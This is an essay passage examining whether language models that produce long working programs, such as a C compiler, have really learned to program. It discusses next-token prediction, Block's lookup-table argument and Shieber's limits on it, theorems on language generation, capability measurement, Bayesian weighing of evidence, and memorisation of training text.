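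Sutskever's argument in the Patel interview depends largely on the model predicting the next token "well enough". Training scores a model on its average success over all tokens. Suppose the novel has six equally likely suspects. A model that gives each suspect the same probability loses about 2.6 bits on the murderer's name, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the novel has 100,000 tokens and the model loses 3 bits on a typical one, its total loss is about 300,000 bits. Solving the murder would reduce that by less than one part in 100,000, so a model could predict detective novels very well without ever solving a murder.

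The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* recounts that in 2017 Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that it had learned to tell happy reviews from angry ones, though nobody had asked it to. A reviewer's mood affects words throughout a review, so tracking it improves many predictions, while knowing the murderer's identity in a mystery novel may improve only one. Training on prediction therefore pushes a model much more strongly to learn what helps often than what helps rarely.

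Other versions of the argument contain the same condition. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines a transcript in which a student questions a physics professor, and argues that a model able to predict the professor's new answer must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor can. That is close to true by definition, but only an experiment can show whether a particular model can predict such answers.

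Predicting a text can also take more skill than writing it did. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from AGI Friday, gives the example of doctors who record how patients with an unfamiliar disease fared. The doctors can record a fever without a theory of the disease, but a model needs something like a theory to predict the fever reliably. Similarly, people who write programming tutorials often run a program and paste its output underneath. To predict that output, a model has to work out what the program does, which the writer left to the computer.

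Running a program can also reveal many mistakes that an average training score hides. One wrong token hardly affects that score, but it can make the whole program fail. A long program that works is therefore evidence that the model did well on the tokens that mattered, not just on most of them. Developers now also reward models for passing tests, which directly trains them to get those tokens right.

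The prediction argument does refute the claim that a system trained to predict text cannot be doing anything more. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution, which shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, although a person doing sums is thinking about neither. The comparison shows that a simple training goal can produce elaborate abilities, but it gives no reason to think that any given model has learned to program. By 2025, Sutskever himself was saying that models generalise far worse than people.

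### More combinations than the training text can hold

A model might still produce correct programs by reusing ones it has seen. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, offer a reason to doubt that this could be enough. Most pieces of text call on several skills at once, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of skills. With 1,000 skills, the number of different sets of six is

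C(1000, 6) ≈ 1.4 × 10^15

A training set of 20 trillion tokens would contain 200 billion passages of 100 tokens. If each passage used six skills, the training set could include at most one in every 7,000 possible six-skill combinations. A model that handles randomly chosen combinations must therefore usually be combining skills in ways that did not appear in its training data. A lookup table of stored passages would almost always lack the right entry.

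Arora and Goyal offer another, theoretical reason to expect models to acquire this ability. They treat each piece of text as the product of a random selection of skills, and assume that a model's avoidable errors in predicting the text show up as wrong answers to questions about it. Based on earlier experiments, they also assume that these avoidable errors decline predictably as models grow. They derive from these assumptions that competence at combinations of skills improves almost in step with competence at single skills.

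Experiments on short texts gave the idea some support. In Skill-Mix (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues asked models to write a few sentences on a given topic that displayed several randomly chosen skills, such as using a metaphor or a particular form of argument. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and the researchers calculated that it was unlikely to have seen all those combinations before. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), smaller models trained on texts that combined two or three skills also got better at combining four and five.

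The counting argument is less secure than the enormous number makes it look, because its conclusion depends on how finely one divides skills and how many one finds in a passage, and there is no agreed way to decide either. If each passage used 20 skills instead of six, it would contain 38,760 different sets of six, and the same training text would have room for every possible set more than five times over. Many sets would still be missing from real text, because common skills keep turning up together.

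A new combination of skills may also be easy to produce. A writer can put a metaphor in one sentence and a syllogism in the next without relating them. A program that reads a file, sorts a list and prints a table may need little more than three familiar pieces in a row. Combining skills is harder when each affects how the others must work, as when using −9999 as a marker changes how `mean_temp` must calculate an average.

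Carlini's compiler is an imperfect example because people have written many C compilers, and the combination of skills they require is well represented in public code. Antirez's script for grouping holiday bookings was tiny by comparison, but the combination of skills it required was less likely to be in public code already. The best evidence would be a program that is both large and unusual.

### Why code is better evidence than prose

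A language model can also write a long, coherent essay, but step 3 is a problem for essays because they can't be compiled or tested as code can. A reader has to judge whether an essay works, and readers fill in missing steps, choose the sensible meaning of a vague sentence, and may not notice when page 40 contradicts page 3. A computer running a program doesn't compensate for errors in these ways.

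Surprisingly small language models can write coherent prose if their training text is simple enough. For TinyStories (2023), Eldan and Li at Microsoft Research had larger models write simple stories using words that a three- or four-year-old would know, then trained very small models on them. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, wrote several paragraphs of consistent story in nearly perfect grammar. Older models with more than ten times as many parameters, trained on ordinary text, had struggled to stay coherent for more than a few words. The small models had learned a real skill, but only for simple stories, so a few coherent paragraphs are weak evidence of any broader ability.

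*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, and functional competence, which is the ability to use language for things like reasoning and keeping track of a situation. The two can be separate in people, since some patients with severe language loss after brain damage can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. Mahowald and colleagues judged the language models of the time to have strong formal competence but uneven functional competence, and warned that people tend to mistake fluent language for thought. That warning still applies, although their assessment of the models is now out of date.

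Code has a similar division between grammar and behaviour, and a machine can check some of each. The faulty `largest` function reads fluently but fails on a list of negative numbers. These checks don't need a language model as the judge, whereas TinyStories and Skill-Mix both used one.

The same automatic checking has a drawback, because developers also use it to train models. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify, and cautioned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November 2026 tests, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AGI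 Friday is enthusiastic about Claude Fable 5 for software but says it is "still not" good at writing.

Working code is therefore strong evidence that a model can write code that passes checks, but much weaker evidence of the general intelligence that people might infer from an equally impressive book. Even within programming, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when scoring is automatic.

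## Could a system produce the right output without the skill?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that had no intelligence but could reply sensibly to anything a person typed for an hour, by looking up its replies in a table. Step 4 of the argument from output assumes that good output can only be explained by the system having learned the task, but a lookup table could also explain it.

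### Block's table

Block was thinking of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. Block imagined a team of programmers who list all the conversations in which the machine's side makes sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they could base its replies on what one person, such as an imaginary Aunt Bertha, would say.

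The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. Yet it would have replied sensibly whatever the judge had typed, so its success in one conversation isn't just luck. Block concluded that even a general capacity for sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, because the kind of processing behind it also matters.

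He thought Martians could be as intelligent as people even if their minds worked quite differently. So the table gives no reason to deny that a language model has a skill merely because it works differently from a human programmer.

### How big the table would have to be

Suppose the judge chooses among only 10 remarks at each turn and takes 100 turns. The first turn can go 10 ways, the first two can go 10 × 10 = 100 ways, and the first n can go 10^n ways. A table with one row for each full conversation therefore needs 10^100 rows. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to hold 10^20 rows. One more turn would make the table 10 times as big.

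Real judges have far more than 10 options. Block considered a rough estimate of 10^1500 conversations, based on 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful choices for each. He argued that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that the table is logically possible but argues that a real test can rule it out beyond practical doubt. He starts by supposing that a machine can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. The chance that it does so in more than three-quarters of k conversations picked at random is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that passes many such tests can therefore almost certainly handle a large share of all possible conversations, including ones that nobody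 tried.

The next step in the argument is that a machine relying on a table needs rows for a large share of all possible conversations, because no one can tell in advance which ones it will have. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length. If the machine's conversations were known in advance, it could store just those, and the space needed would grow only in proportion to their length.

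From this one can calculate how long a table could last. Each bit of unpredictable input doubles the number of possible conversations, so n bits of input need at least 2^n rows, and a table that takes up B bits of storage can last for at most log₂ B bits of conversation. English carries about one bit per letter, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. At 200 words a minute, that makes roughly 17 bits a second. The calculations for Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, give these limits:

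| Where the table is | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| Throughout the observable universe, with instant access | 36.6 seconds |
| Within the distance light can travel during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| In a sphere the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| In a sphere one mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| In the same sphere, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Every figure except the last assumes one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^−35 metres across, which is far denser than any real storage. The limit drops from 36.6 to 27.1 seconds because a reply stored billions of light years away would take billions of years to arrive. A universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds.

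Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case a table of any size could fit inside a head. Shieber answered that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. That limit reduces the 27 seconds to about 18.

The same formula applies to language models. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If it were only a table, it would run out of rows after about 44 bits of unpredictable input, which is roughly nine words of a request.

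One gap in this defence is that a successful test is strong evidence only for the judge who chose the questions. Anyone else reading the transcript has to trust that the judge didn't stick to topics the machine could handle, which is why Shieber compares such transcripts to a "cooked demo". For the same reason, a working program that a developer chose to show is weaker evidence than one written to an outsider's request.

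A system can also produce the right output by using someone else's skill. Block describes a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to the other. He plays brilliantly in both games but needs to remember only one move at a time. An agent that could pass its work to a skilled person or another program could succeed in the same way, so it matters that Carlini's agents had no internet access.

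### Whether a table could be intelligent

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions the step that almost everyone grants Block, which is that the table obviously has no intelligence. His argument depends on the fact that software can replace a calculation with a table of its results. This C function squares a number by repeated addition:

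```c
int square(int n) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) s += n;
    return s;
}
```

If the rest of the program only ever calls `square` with 0, 1, 2 or 3, an optimiser could replace it with this:

```c
int square(int n) {
    static const int t[] = {0, 1, 4, 9};
    return t[n];
}
```

McDermott imagines a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk as she would. In a loop, it reads a message, updates what it knows and replies. Only so many messages fit into an hour, so a long series of mechanical optimisations could turn the loop into a huge set of `if` statements, with a branch for every possible conversation. The result is Block's table. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer, because its behaviour during the hour never changed.

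The lack of an obvious stopping point proves little, since a heap of sand removed one grain at a time also has no obvious point at which it stops being a heap. Someone who sides with Block can say that the original program had the intelligence and the table only preserves its results, as a printed table of logarithms preserves the work of whoever calculated them. But McDermott claims only that one can't dismiss out of hand the idea that the table is intelligent.

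He is more convincing about where such a table could come from. Barring a miraculous accident, either people think up the replies or a program that can already hold the conversation generates them. A table of good answers is therefore evidence of skill somewhere, though not necessarily in the system that uses it. Similarly, a language model's working code could reflect the skill of the people who wrote the code it learned from, rather than its own.

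The two versions of `square` also behave differently when called with 4. The loop returns 16, while the other version reads memory outside its table. Block's machine likewise has no replies after the first hour. Whether or not the machine is intelligent, requests outside its table's range will reveal that it relies on a table.

### Knowing how as having an efficient method

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that a large enough lookup table could carry on a conversation of any limited length. The useful question is therefore how much time and memory a program needs as the conversation gets longer, not whether a program could do it at all.

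A table of answers to multiplication problems can be far larger than the instructions for working them out. A table of the products of all pairs of 20-digit numbers would need about 10^40 rows. The instructions for the method taught in schools fit on a page, and following them takes about 400 single-digit multiplications, plus some adding.

Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having an internal method that can answer a large, perhaps unlimited, set of questions in a reasonable time. This explains how someone can easily work out that 43 × 37 = 1591 and still be stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591. The two questions concern the same fact, but they need different methods, and nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers. On this account, a model knows how to program if it has a reasonably efficient method for handling a wide range of programming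 requests, and a table of finished programs doesn't count as such a method.

Some philosophers and computer scientists go further. In reply to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything, they argued that a compact program could pass only if it contained things like abstract concepts and a capacity for reasoning. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but declines to take a position on it. His caution seems right. A program too small to store its answers one by one must be doing something else, but we can't tell what from its size. Evidence from inside models is a better guide.

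### One long program is still one answer

Shieber's argument relies on the judge in a conversation being able to say anything next, so it doesn't apply to a single program, however long. At 40 characters a line, the 100,000 lines of Carlini's compiler take up 4 megabytes, about the size of a photograph on a phone. A system with no ability to write compilers could store the whole text and print it on request. A program ten times as long would need only ten times the storage. Length may be strong evidence against luck, but it is very poor evidence that the system didn't store the program.

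The range of possible requests matters far more than the size of any one program in judging whether a model has simply stored its answers. Suppose a request for a compiler includes 60 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to support a certain processor or accept a certain shorthand, and each combination needs different code. There are 2^60, or about 10^18, possible requests. Storing a 4-megabyte program for each would take almost 5 × 10^24 bytes, far more than the world's computers can hold. Correct programs for a few dozen of these requests, picked at random, would therefore be better evidence against storage than one enormous program.

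A program can handle a wide range of inputs even if the model that wrote it can't write a wide range of programs. No stored table of C programs could have passed Regehr's random tests, so the repaired compiler must contain a general method for translating C. But the agents produced only one compiler, and a system could have stored the text of a single compiler, including its general method. Testing a model the way Regehr tested the compiler would require asking it for many different programs, with requirements it couldn't predict.

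Even success on many unpredictable requests would rule out only a pure table. McDermott gives the example of a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. A pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program with one storage slot can save the name and print it when asked. Similarly, a stored sorting routine with three blanks that each accept any of 1,000 names covers a billion different texts. Filling in blanks takes very little understanding, but it avoids the exponential growth that makes a pure table impossible.

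Block himself suggested such a mixture, combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and replying with stock questions. He thought such a machine might do as well as most people, since people also get bored, misread things and ramble. McDermott replied that no short list of tricks would greatly reduce a table he estimated at about 10^17,500 entries. In his view, anyone who managed to shrink it that far would have had to solve the hard problems of language in the process.

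The dispute is partly about words, because a human programmer can also fairly be described as having remembered examples and some rules for adapting them. The important question is how much the rules can do. A template can change the names in a function like `mean_temp`, but it can't work out that the function has to skip the −9999 marker declared in another file. Researchers have to measure how much a particular model copies and how much it works out, because logic alone can't establish this.

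### Producing valid strings without identifying the rules

A mathematical result from 2024 shows that a system can keep producing new, valid programs without having worked out the rules that make them valid. A pure table couldn't do this, because it can only produce what is already in it.

In this branch of theory, a language is any set of strings, such as all C programs that compile. A learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and can check whether any given string belongs to any given candidate. An opponent secretly chooses one of the candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The learner sees no examples of strings outside the language, and nobody tells it whether its answers are right.

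In 1967 Mark Gold studied whether a learner could identify the hidden language, meaning that after some finite number of examples its guess would be right and stay right. He proved that for many lists of candidates, including some quite simple ones, no learner can. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set a different goal. After some finite number of examples, every string their learner produces must belong to the hidden language and not have appeared yet. They proved that one method achieves this for every list of infinite languages.

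Their example uses whole numbers instead of strings. The candidates are all the evenly spaced sequences that go up for ever, some with a starting point and some that also go down for ever. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "all numbers from 0 up", which the learner must eventually do because it may be the right answer. The opponent then shows −1 and carries on upwards until the learner guesses "all numbers from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. The opponent thus shows every whole number, and the learner is wrong infinitely often.

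Producing new members is easy by comparison. Once the learner has seen 7 and 10, 13, 16 and 19 must also belong, whatever the hidden sequence is. The learner can produce them without determining whether 8 belongs or where the sequence starts.

Other lists need a cleverer method. Suppose the list begins with all whole numbers, followed by the even numbers, and the hidden language is the even numbers. A learner that trusted the first candidate to fit the examples would go on producing odd numbers for ever, because no example would ever contradict "all whole numbers". Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner is more careful:

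1. At step t, it takes the first t candidates and discards any that the examples contradict.
2. It calls a remaining candidate critical if every remaining candidate before it on the list contains it.
3. It produces a new string from the last critical candidate.

In this case the learner would produce even numbers. If the hidden language were all whole numbers, those even numbers would still be valid, and the learner would drop the smaller candidate when the first odd number appeared.

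The method works in general because the examples eventually contradict every earlier candidate that doesn't contain the whole hidden language. From then on, the hidden language is always critical. Each critical candidate lies inside the critical ones before it, so once the learner has reached the hidden language in the list, the last critical candidate it has reached is either the hidden language or a part of it. Everything the learner produces is then valid, though it may never identify the hidden language.

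However, the learner may end up using only a tiny part of the language. If the hidden language is all C programs that compile, the learner could keep producing new programs that are valid but useless, starting with `int main(void) { return 1; }`, then the same program with `1+1`, then with `1+1+1`, and so on.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most collections of candidate languages, a large class of models cannot learn to cover the whole language without also producing invalid strings. This class includes models based on next-token prediction. They liken the invalid strings to the false but plausible statements that language models make. A learner can avoid invalid strings and still cover the whole language if it also sees examples of strings outside the language. Programs that a compiler rejects are such examples, so training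 with compilers may help a model to write a wider range of valid programs.

Partial coverage is easier. One way to measure it is to list the strings of the language in a fixed order and take the share that the learner ever produces. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), this share can be zero in the long run for Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original method, while later methods guarantee half. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) proves that half is the best possible guarantee. Intuitively, this is because the opponent can keep revealing the next string before the learner produces it. A learner that produces half of the language can still produce almost nothing from long stretches of the list. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for some families of languages no single learner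 is best at filling these gaps, because doing as well as possible on one language means doing worse on another.

These guarantees hold in the limit, but real models learn from finite data. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a fixed number of examples is enough if the list of candidates is finite. For infinite lists there is generally no such number, and there is no way for the learner to determine when it has made its last mistake. Their proofs also assume that every example is valid, whereas the code that language models learn from contains many bugs.

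The theorem also doesn't cover writing a program to a given specification. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend it to prompts, where the opponent supplies the beginning of a string and the learner must complete it validly. But if "valid" only means that the program compiles, the learner could answer a comment asking for the average temperature with a function that always returns zero. One could instead define the language as all pairs of a request and a program that fulfils it. The learner would then need a way to check whether any given pair belongs, and no procedure can do that for every program. So novelty and validity together are weak evidence that a model knows the rules of programming, but the theorem offers no shortcut for writing working programs to other people's specifications.

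## The view that ability means reliable success over a stated range of conditions

On a more cautious view, we should state the range of conditions over which a model reliably succeeds instead of claiming that it "must" have learned to program. The claim "Claude can write a C compiler" is then incomplete until someone specifies which versions of C, with what help, and how often.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a capability to the fragility of a wine glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something hit it hard enough. An engineer measures fragility by increasing the force until the glass breaks. A tester can similarly measure a capability by making a task more demanding, while keeping the system the same, and recording how the chance of success changes. Voudouris and colleagues write this chance as p(v | π, θ),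 where v is the behaviour of interest (here, success), π describes the task and its conditions, and θ stands for the properties of the system.

A single benchmark score does not show how a model's success varies with program size. A model that succeeds on 95% of small programs and 10% of large ones would score 86.5% on a benchmark where 90% of the programs are small, but 18.5% on one where 90% are large. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead rates how much of each ability a task requires and compares those ratings with a profile of the system's abilities. This method predicted success on individual tasks better than the alternatives tested, especially on new kinds of task.

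It can be hard to guess which conditions matter. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely. The decoding steps are the same in both cases. Later models that reason at length before answering do much better, though the likelihood of the message still affects them.

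### What "trying" means for a model

One task isn't enough to test whether a model has an ability. Harding and Sharadin explain why in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, using the example of Kevin, who has to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct answer could be luck, so Kevin has to succeed reliably. He might also fail because the room is dark, so the test has to allow for better conditions. But even reliable success in a well-lit room proves little if Kevin has seen all these vases before and memorised which are forgeries, because he may still have no idea how to detect a forgery.

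Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across a range of requests whenever the best explanation of its output is that the model is directed at X. They call being directed at X "trying", without assuming that the model has a will or intentions.

Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it wasn't adding. If the tester changed 23 to 24, it would still answer 57, while a model that was adding would answer 58. A model that was adding would also give the same answer if the question used the word "plus" instead of the symbol. In general, the output should change when, and only when, the tester changes something that matters to the task.

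This gives a procedure for testing an ability:

1. Choose a range of requests and decide what counts as success.
2. Give the model each request under several sets of background conditions.
3. Discard the outputs that fail the test for trying, using criteria fixed in advance.
4. Check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions.

Step 3 could make a model look better than it is, since a tester who discards nearly everything can get a perfect score from the few outputs left. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution about any ability that a model "tries" to use on only a narrow range of requests.

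Philosophers have long tried to define human abilities by what people would do if they tried. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that newer accounts of this kind inherit some of the old ones' problems. Harding and Sharadin discuss one of these problems, which could affect their own account. If training stopped a model from ever attempting hate speech, the model would seem to have lost the ability to produce it, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. The account might be repaired by requiring that the model have some action available that would usually lead to success.

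### Applying the account to compilers

Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model, and treat the prompt, the method of picking each token and any tools as background conditions. They make an exception for complex software that chains many model calls together, which they think can amount to a new model. Carlini's 16 agents, with their shared files and tests, probably fall under this exception, so their compiler is better evidence about the whole system than about Claude alone.

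A system built around a language model can have abilities that the model alone lacks. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models that had failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi played reasonably well once the software around them added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

To test whether a system was trying to write the compiler someone asked for, a tester could change the language slightly. In C, −7 / 2 gives −3, because whole-number division drops the fraction. The tester could ask for a variant of C that rounds down, giving −4. A compiler copied from existing ones would still give −3. Rewording the request should make no difference. Harding and Sharadin's test requires identical output after an irrelevant change, which is too strict for programs, since the same system may write different code each time. Comparing how the compilers behave makes more sense.

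Carlini showed that a system built on Opus 4.6 could produce a C compiler under his conditions, but one compiler can't show that the system would do so reliably, as this standard requires. Desai and colleagues came closer to measuring reliability because they gave each system repeated attempts at its tasks.

A narrow claim of ability can be true even when a broader one is false. An auctioneer who sold only vases that Kevin has memorised could find him very useful. Likewise, a model that could only reproduce common programs would satisfy users who asked for nothing else, and we could fairly say that it can write those programs.

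### Why a failure is not proof of incapacity

It is possible to perform well without competence, like Millière and Rathkopf's cheating student, or to perform badly despite having it, like their nervous student. One of Harding and Sharadin's examples of success without competence is BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words, and it did worse on examples designed to make those shortcuts fail.

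Models also commonly fail tests despite being competent, sometimes because a test requires an additional skill. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, asked language models to choose the better English sentence from pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, which often revealed more grammatical knowledge than the models' explicit answers did. Programming tests can have the same problem. According to Harding and Sharadin, GPT-4 once appeared to have become worse at a coding task after an update, but it had only changed how it formatted its code, and the scoring method couldn't handle the new format.

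A model may also need more computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model favored "jars" after a few internal steps but "glow sticks" after more, without any retraining.

One process inside a model can also interfere with another. In an experiment on clock-style arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2 on a 12-hour clock, a small network had developed a general method for adding but still made mistakes on new sums until further training removed the answers it had memorised.

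These explanations could be used to excuse any failure, but they are easy to test. If formatting caused the failure, fixing it should let the model succeed. Likewise, the type checks missing from the agents' compiler would be good evidence of inability only if the agents still failed to write them when the instructions and tests required them.

### Does it matter how the model succeeds?

One objection to this view is that reliable success doesn't show how a model achieves it. Harding and Sharadin concede that their test can't distinguish two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions, such as real understanding and a perfect imitation of it. They suggest that researchers may have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

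Voudouris and colleagues would reply that measuring a capability doesn't require knowing the mechanism. An engineer can measure how much force breaks a glass without a theory of how cracks spread. Millière and Rathkopf care about the mechanism, but only about how general it is. In their view, a model with a general procedure for addition is competent even if no human adds that way, whereas a model with a huge table of memorised sums is not.

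This reply seems right about relying on a model in practice, but the mechanism still matters for predicting what happens outside the tested range, as it did for the two versions of `square`. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a sophisticated sceptic who accepts that models write new text but thinks they succeed mainly on tasks close to their training examples. Someone who defines ability by range can agree with much of this, since it is a claim about where the range ends.

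The objection is stronger for people who use "learned to program" in Naur's sense. But the range of requests can include changes to existing programs, which would bring the two standards closer.

### Weighing the explanations

*Deflating Deflationism* describes the reasoning behind many tests of language models as inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for all the evidence. Suppose a model writes a correct sorting function but fails when the request uses unfamiliar variable names. Memorisation explains both results better than an ability to write sorting functions does, unless something else about the new request caused the failure.

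A rival explanation has to be incompatible with the claim that the model has learned to program. "It only predicts the next token" is compatible with that claim, since learning to predict code may involve learning to program. Grzankowski and colleagues add that this explanation would fit any output, so it can't predict which tasks a model will fail. Copying is a much better rival explanation because it predicts that the model will fail on requests unlike anything in its training data.

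Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a calculation:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(output | learned) / P(output | not learned)

The prior odds express how likely someone thought it was, before seeing the output, that the model had learned to program. The fraction measures how much more likely the output is if the model has learned than if it has not. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) makes more elaborate use of Bayes' rule to estimate eight kinds of capability from the tasks that AI systems pass and fail.

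**All the numbers in this example are invented.** "Learned" means that the model succeeds on 80% of unfamiliar requests of a certain kind. Each percentage is the chance of the result if the explanation in its row is true.

| Explanation | One long program passes the tests supplied with the task | One program for an unfamiliar request passes hidden tests at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned to program | 50% | 80% |
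| It copied existing code | 30% | 20% |
| A checker picked out a working version from many faulty ones | 30% | 10% |
| It fitted the program to the supplied tests | 40% | 30% |

If someone starts by giving each of the four explanations a 25% chance, the odds that the model has learned to program are 1 to 3. The long program is 1.5 times as likely if the model has learned as it is on average under the three rival explanations, so it raises the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. An even longer program would add little evidence against any of the rivals.

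Suppose instead that an outsider makes five varied requests and all five programs pass. If the results are independent under each explanation, their probabilities multiply. The chance of five passes is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, if the model has learned. Under the rival explanations it is 0.2⁵, 0.1⁵ and 0.3⁵, which average about 0.0009. Five passes are therefore about 356 times as likely if the model has learned, which raises the odds that it has from 1:3 to about 119:1, a probability of more than 99%.

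If only three of the five programs pass, the odds are about even, because two failures in five would be fairly surprising from a model that succeeds 80% of the time. But a failure should not change the odds if it was equally likely under every explanation, as it would be if the scoring software rejected every program because of its formatting.

The result for five passes depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If there is a 10% chance that the outsider took all five requests from a textbook whose solutions are in the training data, a model that only copies would have about a 10% chance of passing all five, and the odds would fall from 119 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a question with only the names changed may still be too close to one the model has seen, and that there is no settled rule for how different it must be. Five requests that differ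 only in wording could therefore provide little more evidence than one.

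## Is the working code copied or recombined from training data?

If models copy, they should fail on requests unlike anything in their training data. Copying can mean reproducing stored code word for word, translating it into another language, or joining familiar pieces in a new order. Evidence against word-for-word copying may do little to rule out the other two.

### The sceptics' case

Careful sceptics claim that models reassemble code they have seen, not that they paste in whole programs. Suppose someone asks for a booking system for a dog hotel. The request may be new, but public code contains many booking systems, and most of them differ from this one mainly in the names they use. A model could take a familiar design, fill it with familiar functions and adjust the names until everything fits. The result would be long because such programs are long, coherent because the design came from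 coherent programs, and working because the parts already worked. The first three steps of the argument from output would then be due to the people who wrote the training data.

Carlini's compiler fits this account well, since people have written many C compilers and Lattner saw nothing novel in this one. Early on, antirez held much the same view, that models could "at most, interpolate" between things they had seen.

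Sutskever had argued in 2023 that good prediction requires understanding, but in his November 2025 interview with Patel he made a comparison that supports the sceptics. One student wants to be the best competitive programmer and practises for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorising every technique. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations to train on. He also suspected that developers take ideas for training tasks from the benchmarks they want to do well on, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness.

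This comparison is only a limited challenge to the argument from output. After 10,000 hours of practice, the first student can solve competition problems, including new ones of the usual kinds. Sutskever's complaint is that the skill doesn't extend far beyond what the student practised. He is disputing how broad a model's ability is, so someone could accept his comparison and still reject the idea that models copy.

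### How much text a model can store

Models can store long, coherent text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 published books from four commercial models. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

That percentage comes from a strict measure. A program compares the model's output with the book and finds the stretches of words that match exactly and come in the same order. It joins neighbouring stretches if only a few words separate them, and then discards any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the number of matching words left, divided by the number of words in the book:

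score = matching words in long passages / words in the book

Suppose the book has 1,000 words. The output matches 70 words, gets three wrong, and then matches another 60. The program joins the two matches into one passage and counts 130 words, leaving out the three wrong ones. A separate match of 90 words would not count, because it is under the 100-word minimum. The score is therefore 13%. The minimum is there because a model could match a short phrase by chance but is very unlikely to match 100 words in a row that way.

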